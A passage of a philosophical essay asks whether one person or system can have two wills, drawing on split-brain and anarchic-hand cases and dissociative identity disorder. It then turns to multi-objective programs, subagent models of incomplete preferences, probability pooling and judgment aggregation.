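A burst aneurysm damaged the brain of a woman known as MS when she was 48. In the following months, if she opened the wardrobe with one hand to choose some clothes, her other hand would shut it. *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum* reports that these conflicts had mostly stopped two and a half years later, though they occasionally came back when she was under stress.

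If MS chose to open the wardrobe and at the same moment chose to keep it shut, she would be an example of one person willing opposite things. But hands can also move without anyone choosing to move them. The bleeding had damaged most of her *corpus callosum*, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two halves, or hemispheres. Surgeons have cut the same band to treat severe epilepsy, and most of the evidence about whether dividing a brain can divide a will comes from their patients.

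### The operation

Epileptic seizures often begin in one hemisphere and spread to the other. If a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, a seizure may stay on one side, so the patient has a better chance of remaining conscious. People disagreed about what such a cut would do to the mind long before anyone tried it, as *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (Schechter, 2018) recounts. In 1860, the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that it would turn one soul into two, as cutting a worm makes two worms. William McDougall, a psychologist who did not believe that the mind is material, was so sure his consciousness would stay whole that he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his corpus callosum if he ever became incurably ill.

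The first operations, around 1940, seemed to support McDougall, because the neurologist who examined the patients found almost nothing wrong with them. Schechter thinks the surgeon probably had not cut the whole corpus callosum. The examiners also did not yet know how to test one hemisphere at a time.

Roger Sperry and Ronald Myers solved that problem in animals in the 1950s. They cut the corpus callosum and also the crossing point of the optic nerves, so that each eye served only one hemisphere. An animal could then learn to pick circles over crosses with its left eye open and the opposite with its right, without confusing the two. An ordinary person has one power of sight even though she has two eyes. These animals came much closer to having two, and they also seemed to have acquired two sets of preferences. However, they used one eye at a time, so no animal had to act on both preferences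 at once.

Surgeons in Los Angeles revived the split-brain operation in humans in 1962. Their first patient, Bill Jenkins, scored zero when a psychologist asked him to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Joseph Bogen, one of the surgeons, and Michael Gazzaniga, Sperry's student, persuaded the psychologist to let Jenkins use one hand at a time, and he did well with his left hand alone. The psychologist did not know what they were looking for and objected that Jenkins was supposed to use both hands.

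### What the hand draws and what the mouth reports

The tests that Sperry and Gazzaniga developed depend on how the brain is wired. When someone stares at a point on a screen, whatever appears to the left of it reaches the right hemisphere first, and whatever appears to the right reaches the left. Fine touch also crosses over, and each hand is controlled mainly by the opposite hemisphere. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech. Normally the corpus callosum passes information between the hemispheres at once. After surgeons cut it, an experimenter can show something to one hemisphere and then ask for an answer in speech or from a particular hand.

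In one of Sperry's experiments, a dollar sign appeared on the left of the screen and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen a question mark and denied seeing anything on the left. He then closed his eyes and used his left hand to draw what he had seen, which came out as a dollar sign. Asked what he had drawn, he said without hesitation that it was a question mark. When a patient in this situation opens his eyes, he corrects himself, but he may say that he drew the dollar sign by mistake.

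*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about these cases, describes two similar tests of a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, and he could not explain why. In the other test, a number appeared on his left and he had to guess it aloud. After each guess his left hand pointed up or down, until he said the right number. The reviewers note that Joe may have known the number all along and needed help only in finding the word for it, even though the test looks like a game between two players, only one of whom knows the answer.

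Schechter warns that it is controversial to say that Joe's right hemisphere knew the number and his left hemisphere did not. We can explain his answers by tracing where the information went, without saying that half a brain knows or sees anything. Locke's warning against treating powers as agents applies to hemispheres too, at least until we have some reason to think that a hemisphere can choose.

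In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) reports that patients using only the right hemisphere could find an object by touch from a description such as "container for liquids". They could also pick out photographs of themselves and their families, and give pictures a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They seemed to appreciate the need for fire insurance. If Sperry is correct, the right hemisphere supports much of the understanding and evaluation that choosing requires, and far more than a dog has.

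That is still not a second will. The man who drew the dollar sign was following the experimenter's instructions both when he spoke and when he drew. His two answers show that different information guided his speech and his left hand, but not that he made two decisions about what was worth doing.

A boy known as P.S. provides better evidence, because he could understand and produce words with either hemisphere. In *A divided mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) report asking him what job he wanted. He said aloud, "draughtsman". When they put the question so that only his right hemisphere received the key words, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with letter tiles. They concluded that he was the first split-brain patient clearly to have "double conscious processes". The two answers express different ambitions, not just different information. But many boys want both careers and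 might mention either one when asked. The answers would show two streams of judgement only if his hemispheres kept giving different answers and he never weighed them against each other.

### Hands that get in each other's way

Conflict between the hands looks more like a clash of wills because it happens without an experimenter arranging it. Soon after the operation, some split-brain patients say that the left hand will not do what they want, or does what they don't want. Schechter reports that this early phase lasts days, weeks or months. Most patients then recover well, but some still complain of trouble with the left hand. It unbuttons a shirt they are trying to button, pushes away the paper they are reading, or takes things off a supermarket shelf that they don't intend to buy.

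Neurologists call a hand *anarchic* if it makes smooth, purposeful movements that the person does not intend. Sergio Della Sala and other neuropsychologists distinguish this from an *alien* hand, which the person feels is not her own. *The Role of White Matter Disconnection*, a study of one patient, describes the anarchic hand as a rare condition that can follow damage to either hemisphere, usually with damage to the corpus callosum. People can develop it without surgery, as MS did. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome*, a review of published cases, includes a 15-year-old girl with a badly wasted corpus callosum, whose left hand closed doors when she tried to open them.

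These movements have a goal, but they may not express a choice. *Structural connectivity in a paediatric case of anarchic hand syndrome* describes a theory on which two systems in the brain prepare movements. One, near the midline, prepares the movements that a person starts herself, and the other prepares responses to her surroundings. If an injury damages the midline system on one side, nearby objects trigger the opposite hand's movements, so it picks up a cup because the cup is there. On this theory, a patient with an anarchic hand has one will, which no longer controls that hand.

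The theory accounts well for hands that grasp at whatever is near them. It is less convincing about MS's wardrobe, since an open door does not usually make people shut it, though it might. The same paper found no obvious damage near the midline in its own patient, a child. It favours a different explanation, that an injured corpus callosum keeps the dominant hemisphere from controlling the other hand. That explanation leaves open whether anything capable of choice controls the hand instead.

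*An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* argues that we should not confuse such conflicts with a contest between two personalities, because the patients complain of a disobedient limb and never mention anyone else inside them. But these complaints are spoken, and speech depends on the left hemisphere in most patients, so we should not expect the complaints to reveal a second chooser who could not speak. Sperry's photographs are more helpful because patients can answer by pointing. They identify themselves as the same person with either hemisphere. So even if MS had two opposed volitions, there is no sign that either belonged to someone who thought she was not MS.

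### Is only perception divided?

In everyday life, split-brain patients are hard to tell from anyone else, and they say they feel unchanged. De Haan and colleagues add that the patients can nearly always report that something has appeared and where it is, in any part of their visual field. So when Sperry's patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, some may have meant that they could not say what had appeared there.

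*Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017), by Yair Pinto and colleagues, reports tests on two patients whose surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum. Neither patient could compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But both could identify objects, their locations and their orientations well above chance, and they did so equally well whether they answered with either hand or in words. This was also true when they felt confident of their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync.

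If that is right, the patients have two streams of information but only one centre of decision, since they can express whatever they decide with either hand. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) later defended a similar division between automatic processes that the operation splits and conscious ones that it leaves whole. Choosing for reasons would presumably be conscious.

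Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that *cross-cueing* could produce the same results without any single conscious control. In cross-cueing, one hemisphere passes information to the other through something the patient does. For example, if the word "CAT" appears on a patient's left, he may trace the letters with his left forefinger on the back of his right hand, and then say the word. An eye or face movement too small for anyone else to notice could also carry the information.

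The disagreement matters for counting wills, because two people who coordinate by signals are still two people. If Volz and Gazzaniga are right, the patient's good performance may resemble that of an experienced pair of dancers. De Haan and colleagues list two other possible explanations: many connections deeper in the brain survive the operation, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. All three explanations may be partly true.

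*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports new data from four patients in Germany. Three had a completely cut corpus callosum, and the fourth, BT, kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the place with either the same hand or the other one. In another, the patient had to name an object by touch.

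| Patient | Cut | Touch shown with the same hand | Touch shown with the other hand | Objects named from the right hand | Objects named from the left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | Complete | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| NR | Complete | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| LJ | Complete | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

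TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand when it held an object, though she could easily show with that hand where the experimenter had touched it. She could not arrange four blocks in a square with her right hand, and said something must be wrong with her eyes. She then made most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues see no evidence here of the unity of action that Pinto and colleagues reported.

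TJ's results are striking, but the others are less decisive. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand. The study counts this as a failure because, with a one-in-five chance of guessing each object, his score narrowly missed the usual threshold for ruling out luck. He also did equally well with either hand at the blocks. Pinto and colleagues used different tasks from these. The safest conclusion is that patients who have had the same operation differ in how divided they are, so the number of wills may differ too.

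### A centimetre of fibres

BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but, according to Fernandez (2025) in *New findings in split-brain science*, stopped because a nearby artery was becoming dangerously congested. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned BT and other patients to measure how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. They compared six patients, four with complete cuts and two with partial ones, with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. This coordination had largely broken down in the four patients with complete cuts, but it looked almost normal in BT, who had lost about 90 percent of the corpus callosum.

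So we can't tell how divided a person is from the proportion of fibres a surgeon has cut. BT had lost nine-tenths of them, but he did not behave as though he were almost two agents. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suggests that the fibres at the back may be enough for a unified consciousness. The scans do not show this directly, because they measured synchronised activity in people at rest, not what those people experienced or chose.

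MS had also kept the back of her corpus callosum, and some of the front, but her hands still worked against each other for months. The difference may be that BT had had six years to recover before the tests. Miller suspects that the brain does most of its reorganising in the first year. If MS did have two centres of decision after her stroke, they probably merged gradually as she recovered.

De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence so far cannot show whether a split-brain patient is one conscious agent or two. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice by imagining something, such as an activity. Researchers would use a scanner to try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If there are two agents, their choices should often differ.

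This would be a much better test of two wills than drawing a dollar sign, since the patient would have to choose. Repeatedly making different choices at the same time would be hard to explain with only one centre of decision. Matching choices would be weaker evidence for a single will, since two wills in one brain would have much the same tastes and might often agree.

### How many minds, and how many wills?

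In "Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness" (1971), Thomas Nagel asked how many minds a split-brain patient has and found every answer "unacceptable for one reason or another", as Schechter quotes him. What patients do with the right hemisphere seems too intelligent to be automatic, as it would have to be if they had only one mind, which went with the left hemisphere. Outside the laboratory, they behave too much like one person to have two minds. Nor is it easy to see how they could have one mind most of the time and two during experiments, since an experimenter only flashes pictures on a screen. Nagel suspected that no whole number of minds fits.

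If Nagel is right that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds, she presumably has no whole number of wills either. This is less mysterious if we count centres of decision, because whether two considerations compete can depend on what she is deciding. When she decides whether to go out in the rain, everything she knows about the weather may influence a single decision. When she reaches for something on a supermarket shelf, her shopping list may have no effect on her left hand. We can describe each case accurately and still have no answer to how many centres she has in general, just as there is no exact number of clouds in the sky.

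The philosopher Tim Bayne, who also contributed to the joint review, argued in a 2008 paper that the patient has a single consciousness that switches between the hemispheres. He relied partly on experiments by Jerre Levy, Colwyn Trevarthen and Sperry, who showed patients a face made of two different halves. Patients usually went by the half on the right when they had to name the face, and by the half on the left when they had to find a matching picture, whichever hand they used to do so. They did not seem to give two answers at once.

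On Bayne's view, a patient never makes two conscious choices at the same moment, though she may draw on different information and aims from one moment to the next. The guessing game fits this view, because Joe's spoken guesses and his pointing took turns. MS's case is harder to explain, because one hand was opening the wardrobe while the other was shutting it. Bayne could say that at least one of these movements was automatic. He can say the same about experiments in which patients search both sides of a screen in parallel, because a search need not be conscious. If willing has to be conscious, his view rules out two wills at work at once. It allows one power of choosing that works first in one place and then in another, and it could also allow two powers used in turn.

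Schechter defends a third answer. She points out that three attractive claims cannot all be true: a split-brain patient has two minds, the patient is one person, and each person has exactly one mind. Most philosophers have given up one of the first two, but Schechter gives up the third. She thinks there are two thinkers and two intentional agents in at least some patients, including P.S., and calls them R and L after the hemispheres. She does not think this is true of every patient.

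Schechter thinks two sets of mental states belong to two thinkers when one can affect the other mainly by indirect routes, such as looking at what the hand has drawn. The patient who drew the dollar sign found out what he had drawn by opening his eyes and looking at the paper. An ordinary person also learns things by looking, but she does not need to look to find out what she is trying to draw. Schechter accepts that some direct connections survive deeper in the brain, and Sperry found that emotions spread to both sides, but she does not think these connections carry enough to make the patient a single thinker.

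Schechter nevertheless argues that R and L are parts of one person. Neither recognises the other or can tell itself apart from the other. Peter and Paul know that they are two people, and they can make promises to each other and blame each other for breaking them. R and L cannot do this, and other people treat them as a single person responsible for everything the body does.

This view comes closest to giving one person two independent wills. R and L would each have its own judgements, either could act without the other, and they could aim at opposite things. It is less clear that the person chooses by both wills. R chooses by one and L by the other, and the person seems to choose only through them, which invites Hauser's objection that whatever does the choosing already looks like somebody.

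Schechter has a better reply than the theologians Hauser criticised, because she does not claim that R could be a person without L. But when the patient says he drew the dollar sign by mistake, he accepts the drawing as his own without knowing why he drew it. This shows that people readily take responsibility for what their bodies do, but not that the man who speaks chose to draw a dollar sign.

Even if cutting the corpus callosum results in two agents, it doesn't follow that everyone has two. While the connections are whole, what reaches one hemisphere can compete directly with what reaches the other, which makes the hemispheres a single centre of decision. The physician Arthur Wigan argued in 1844 that we all have two minds, because people can lose most of one hemisphere and still manage fairly well. But surviving such a loss shows only that one hemisphere can be enough. Similarly, Aristotle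 would not infer from a divided insect that it had two souls before the cut.

### Identities that take turns

In *dissociative identity disorder*, formerly called multiple personality disorder, the apparent division is between two or more identities that take control at different times, rather than between the hemispheres. The identities may have different names, manners and wishes, and the person often reports that in one identity she cannot remember what she did in another.

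If each identity had its own store of memories, each would have its own evidence to choose by. Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested whether memories are separate in this way on 11 patients, 27 ordinary volunteers and 23 volunteers pretending to have the disorder. They used a concealed information task, which relies on people's tendency to respond differently to a detail they recognise, even if they deny recognising it. The patients said that in one identity they had no memory of certain details of their lives, but their responses indicated that they recognised those details. Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, note that amnesia is a core diagnostic criterion, although earlier research had indicated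 that memories do transfer between identities.

These findings weaken the case for two minds sealed off from each other. They don't mean that the patients were lying, since someone can sincerely believe that she has forgotten a thing that still affects her. Two identities could also share every memory and still want different things, just as two sisters may read the same diary and disagree about what to do. Whether there are two streams of judgement depends on how a person weighs what she knows, which a memory test does not measure.

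Psychologists also disagree about where the identities come from. On the trauma model, a child who suffers severe abuse copes by keeping some experiences apart from the rest, and these grow into separate identities. Supporters point out that most patients report such abuse. On the sociocognitive model, which Nicholas Spanos defended in the 1990s, people learn from therapists, books and films to think of themselves as several selves, and they need not be pretending. Its supporters point to the sharp rise in diagnoses after the 1973 bestseller *Sybil*, about a woman with 16 personalities.

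Neither model settles how many wills a patient has. Trauma might leave someone with one power of choosing and several sets of fears and habits. A patient who learned to live as two people might still have a divided will, because learning can change how someone makes decisions. The answer depends on whether the reasons a patient has in one identity can still compete with those she has in another.

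### Whose act was it?

Courts have had to decide such cases while psychologists still disagree about them. In Ohio in 1982, Robin Grimsley appealed against a conviction for drunk driving, arguing that another identity, Jennifer, had been driving. The court ruled in *State v. Grimsley* that only one person was driving the car, and that it was enough for criminal liability that whichever identity was in control was conscious and acting voluntarily.

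A federal appeals court took a different approach in *United States v. Denny-Shaffer* (1993). Bridget Denny-Shaffer had taken a newborn from a hospital. There was evidence that her main or "host" identity had not been in control and had not known what was happening, and the court held that a jury should be allowed to consider whether she was insane.

The Ohio court asked whether the human being acted voluntarily, so it did not need to count wills. The federal court needed a reason to treat the host's knowledge as the person's own. The host's being in control most of the time is not obviously a good enough reason, since working the longest hours in a business does not make one partner its sole owner.

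In *Jekyll on Trial* (1997), written with Stephen Behnke, the legal scholar Elyn Saks argues, without ranking the identities, that people with the disorder should generally not be held responsible for a crime unless all their identities knew about it and went along with it. Otherwise, the punishment would fall on an identity that had done nothing wrong. This reasoning is most persuasive if the identities are separate people. Saks thinks it also works if they are parts of one divided person, and this is plausible. A person who cannot draw on all her own reasons when deciding what to do may deserve an excuse even if she has only one will, because that will is badly impaired.

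The philosopher Stephen Braude argues in *First Person Plural* (1991) that a single subject underlies a person's dissociative identities, although he grants that the identities can be distinct centres of self-awareness. They share a language and many skills, and they seem to arise to deal with one person's problems. Braude thinks we can explain this only if something unified produces them. This is a plausible account of how the identities began, but a weaker account of who chooses now, because identities with a single origin may still have become divided.

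### Taking turns and working together

Even if the identities were as separate as some patients say, taking turns would not require two powers of choosing. The woman who signed her consent form on Monday and cancelled on Tuesday changed her mind, but she had one will. A patient who signs under one name and cancels under another may also be using one power, though with different memories, moods and aims. John of Damascus would call this a difference in the mode of willing. If she recovers and one identity disappears, she loses a way of choosing but not necessarily a power to choose. Someone who thinks like Rovane may still count two persons if each identity separately tries to make sense of its own life.

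Some patients describe something closer to two wills at work at once, saying that they watch while another identity acts or hear it object to what they are doing. These cases would be a better comparison with Morris's two minds in Christ than simple alternation between identities. But if a patient hears the objection and takes it into account, it competes with her other reasons, as the dread of surgery does in someone without the disorder. A case would show a second will only if the objecting identity reached its own decision while the other identity was making a different one.

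It would be difficult to test whether someone with dissociative identities makes two choices at once. Experimenters can show a split-brain patient two pictures at the same instant and, at least in principle, look for a choice in each hemisphere. In someone with dissociative identities, they do not know where in the brain to look for the second choice, and they usually have to ask the identities one after the other.

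## Does a system with several objectives have several wills?

No one can yet observe how a patient's brain turns her reasons into a decision, but we can sometimes easily see how a computer program decides, because an engineer wrote the rule it follows. Suppose a hospital uses a program to choose its timetable for surgery. The program has two *objectives*, or measures that its designers built it to promote: short waits for patients and rest for staff. Timetable A scores 10 for short waits and 0 for rest, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on each.

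The hospital can run only one timetable, so something has to turn the program's two scores into one choice. This is a reason to doubt that the program has two wills.

### Adding the scores or comparing the worst ones

The usual method is a weighted sum. The program multiplies each score by a weight that represents how much that objective matters, adds the results, and picks the timetable with the highest total. If both weights are one half, A and B each get 5 and C gets 4. If the hospital shifts weight towards short waits, A's total rises above 5, and if it shifts weight towards rest, B's does. C gets 4 whatever the weights are, as long as they add up to one, so the program never picks it.

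A different rule compares the timetables by their worse score. That score is 0 for both A and B but 4 for C, so the program picks C.

Engineers often face this problem when they train programs by reward. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a collection of test problems, most reward-based methods that combine objectives use weighted sums for their simplicity. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains the limitation geometrically. If we plot the best available compromises as a curve, a weighted sum finds only those where the curve bulges outwards. Where the curve bends inwards, as at C, the sum finds only the ends of that section.

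The survey also describes the *Tchebycheff* rule, which measures how far each option falls short of an ideal on each objective and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If the ideal is 10 on both objectives, C falls short by 6 on each, while A and B each fall short by 10 on one. With equal weights the rule picks C, and with very unequal weights it picks A or B. In the experiments in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), this rule found several, but not all, of the compromises that weighted sums had missed. The choice of rule matters only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tuned the software that surrounds an AI agent, and in one test a single design ended up best on both objectives.

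There is still a reason to prefer weighted sums. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) summarises a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that a group and all its members choose among risky options by maximising expected utility, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. Then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The worse-score rule runs into difficulty if we add a coin toss between A and B. The toss gives each objective 5 on average, so a member who cared only about short waits and a member who cared only about rest would both prefer it to C. If the program applies the rule after the coin has landed, the toss scores 0 and the program picks C against both members. If it applies the rule to the averages, it ranks the toss above both A and B, though it ranks those two equally. Someone who maximises expected utility would be indifferent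 between two equally good options and a coin toss between them.

So a weighted sum makes the program behave more like one consistent chooser under risk, but the worse-score rule is also a single decision procedure. In both, the two objectives compete to settle one choice, which is our criterion for a single centre of decision. Likewise, if the patient who wants to keep both her hearing and her life comes to care more about her hearing, her weights change, but she does not gain another power of choosing.

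### Two vetoes

Suppose the designers replace the rule with two *subagents*, parts of the system that we can describe as having preferences and acting on them. One ranks timetables only by their score for short waits, and the other only by their score for rest. Each can veto any change from the current timetable that would lower the score it uses. The designers also add a timetable A+, which scores 11 for short waits and 1 for rest.

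| Proposed change | Short waits | Rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to A | 4 to 10 | 4 to 0 | The rest subagent vetoes it |
| C to A+ | 4 to 11 | 4 to 1 | The rest subagent vetoes it |
| A to C | 10 to 4 | 0 to 4 | The waits subagent vetoes it |
| A+ to C | 11 to 4 | 1 to 4 | The waits subagent vetoes it |
| A to A+ | 10 to 11 | 0 to 1 | Both accept it |

If the system moves whenever the new timetable ranks higher, no single complete and transitive ranking of the timetables fits this behaviour. A complete ranking puts one of any two options higher or makes them tie.

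1. The system will not move from A to C or from C to A, so A and C must tie.
2. It will not move from A+ to C or from C to A+, so A+ and C must tie.
3. If A and A+ both tie with C, they tie with each other, because the ranking is transitive.
4. But the system moves from A to A+ and would refuse to move back, so A+ must rank higher than A.

The third and fourth steps contradict each other. The system has *incomplete preferences*, because it has no preference between A and C but doesn't regard them as equally good.

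A complete ranking combined with a dislike of change could explain the choices in the table, but not the choices subagents would make if we added a timetable that scores 12 and 2. A commenter on Wentworth's post about subagents suggested a similar explanation. Suppose the system ranks A lowest, C in the middle and A+ highest, and moves only when the gain exceeds a threshold. It might then accept the move from A to A+ and refuse each of the smaller moves to and from C. With the new timetable added, subagents would accept a move to it from A+ and still block every move between it and C. To match them, the system would have to accept the moves from A to A+ and from A+ to the new timetable, which puts the new timetable more than twice the threshold above A. But it would also have to refuse the moves from A to C and from C to the new timetable, which puts the new timetable at most twice the threshold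 above A.

We still can't infer that the system contains two choosers, because a programmer could get the same behaviour with one instruction to change the timetable only if neither score falls.

### Does a committee explain anything?

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that subagents are a natural way to describe such preferences. His example is an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, mushroom or pepperoni, but would swap either for a pizza with both. He showed that a committee can represent any preferences that aren't circular, if it makes only changes that no member objects to. With finitely many options, a finite committee is enough. The timetables need two members, and more complicated preferences may need more.

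Wentworth also had real systems in mind. A financial market may respond differently to the same prices depending on which traders have become rich, even though each trader behaves consistently. People's choices also seem to depend on how they reached their present situation. If we could work out someone's preferences from a complete brain scan, Wentworth would bet on finding something closer to several negotiating optimisers than to one.

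One commenter objected that the requirement of unanimity alone explains the system's behaviour, since the same two subagents would produce quite different behaviour if one could take over whenever it was unhappy. Wentworth agreed that the behaviour comes mostly from how the subagents interact. Another commenter worried that the argument proves too much, since people who say the mind has parts usually mean more than that it has incomplete preferences.

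Wentworth replied that avoiding circular preferences is a serious constraint that most possible systems would not satisfy. He also conjectured that committee-like behaviour will rarely evolve without a committee-like architecture, because most small changes to any other design would make it waste resources. This may be true of evolved creatures, but it gives us no reason to think the timetable program contains two choosers, because its designer can write the unanimity rule directly.

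Wentworth later withdrew part of his original claim. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that members with vetoes can often do better by signing a contract. In the timetable case, the waits subagent could agree to allow some moves from A to C if the rest subagent allowed some moves from C to A+. They could set the chances of these moves so that the hospital used C as often as before. The only overall effect would be that the hospital sometimes used A+ instead of A, which is better for both subagents. After enough contracts of this kind, the committee would behave like one agent with a complete ranking. The argument assumes that the members expect the same offers, and that they ignore the future when they vote but plan for it when they sign. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the second assumption is odd, though a designer could do the planning for the members.

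Even if the contract works, it doesn't show that two wills have become one. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the contract with two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza and disagree about anchovies. After signing, the friends order as one consistent customer would, but they are still two people with different tastes.

### One chooser with gaps

A single person can also have incomplete preferences. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) gives the example of someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still can't decide after the dollar is added, she has what he calls a preferential gap. She might have such a gap even if she had only one will and no part of her was vetoing anything.

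The usual objection to gaps is that they let people make foolish trades. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines cases in which someone ends up paying for what she could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices she would face. The woman might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. This policy never requires her to act against a preference. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Bradley also denies that rationality requires complete preferences.

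In Wentworth and Lorell's problem, by contrast, the committee misses a gain. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both sorts of mistake if it compares whole plans. If the program has timetable A and foresees that accepting C will let it move on to A+, it can accept C for that reason. Petersen also argues that such an agent need not fill in all its gaps over time. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay.

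We can't tell from behaviour alone whether we are looking at one will or several, because a chooser with one will may behave like a committee, and two people with a good contract may behave like one chooser.

### Multiplying probabilities

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer a mathematical theory of how component agents might combine inside an AI model. They represent an agent by the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes, assuming that an agent implicitly favours what it predicts. An outcome's utility for a component is the logarithm of the probability the component assigns to it. They chose this measure because developers train language models to assign high log-probabilities to the training text.

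To combine the components, Lee and colleagues use *logarithmic pooling*:

1. Give each component a weight, so that the weights add up to one.
2. For each outcome, raise each component's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results.
3. Divide by the total over all outcomes, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model that recommends treatments has two equally weighted components. The table compares multiplying their probabilities in this way with averaging them.

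| Recommendation | Component 1 | Component 2 | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.90 |
| Tablets | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Waiting | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

A component gains from pooling if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own. Here each component's expected utility is about −0.375 under its own probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities raises it to about −0.360, so both gain. Surgery, which both favour, becomes more likely, and the outcomes they disagree about become less likely. Averaging the probabilities instead lowers each component's expected utility to about −0.417, so both lose.

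Lee and colleagues prove that averaging the components' probabilities can't make one component better off without making another worse off. Multiplying them can make every component better off, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes and two components that differ, the combined probability always lies between theirs. If both favour surgery, for example, the combined probability of surgery is lower than the one assigned by the component that favours it more strongly, so that component is worse off. Even with more outcomes, some sets of components can't all gain, whatever their weights. And if a component that gains is itself made of parts, some of those parts may lose.

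These theorems give conditions under which components could belong together to their mutual benefit, but they don't determine how many components a model has. Another theorem in the paper shows that if a model gives every outcome some probability, we can split it into as many distinct components as we like that combine to give exactly the same probabilities. If each of these components had a will, the model would have as many wills as we liked. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the components correspond to identifiable parts of a real model.

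The assumption that agents favour what they predict is also doubtful for wills, since a forecaster may be sure that a storm is coming and wish it weren't. Even if we accept it, multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding weighted utilities and converting the total back into probabilities. The result is one set of probabilities, from which the model produces one action, so this is again a single procedure with several inputs.

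### Three judges

A group can also reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
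| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority opinions are inconsistent even though each judge's own opinions are consistent. If the court votes on the verdict, it finds the defendant not liable. If it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, it finds him liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. In another example, three workers vote on the reasons for giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each reason, which implies that the group should buy the equipment, but every worker thinks it should not.

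List and Pettit prove that no procedure, majority voting included, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements while accepting any consistent opinions from the group's members, treating all members alike and treating all questions alike. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. It might let a chairman decide, for example, or give priority to the premises, as the court does when it finds the defendant liable.

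In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit uses cases like the court's to argue that some groups have minds that we can't simply infer from their members' minds. The verdict alone is weak evidence that the court has a mind or will of its own, because a pocket calculator could count the votes on each premise and produce the same result. List and Pettit's example of a political party is more persuasive. The party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and it can't ignore its earlier decisions. If the party revises its plans to keep them consistent, those plans form a system of intentions that may differ from any member's.

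*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a test for the United States Supreme Court. When the court's stated reasons differ from the reasons most of its judges hold, researchers can check which carries more weight in later cases. If the stated reasons carry as much weight, that would support the idea that the court has a mind of its own. But later judges might follow the stated reasons merely because the rules of precedent require it.

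Even if the court has a will, it does not also have the judges' wills. When Judge 2 denies that there was a contract, the court doesn't deny it. The three judges and the court would be four bearers with one will each.

### When would one system have two wills?

The timetable program probably has no will at all by the standards of Aquinas, Scotus or Reid. It doesn't understand short waits as good, and it can't refrain from following its rule. A second objective doesn't change this. For the sake of argument, though, we can suppose that the systems are sophisticated enough to will something.

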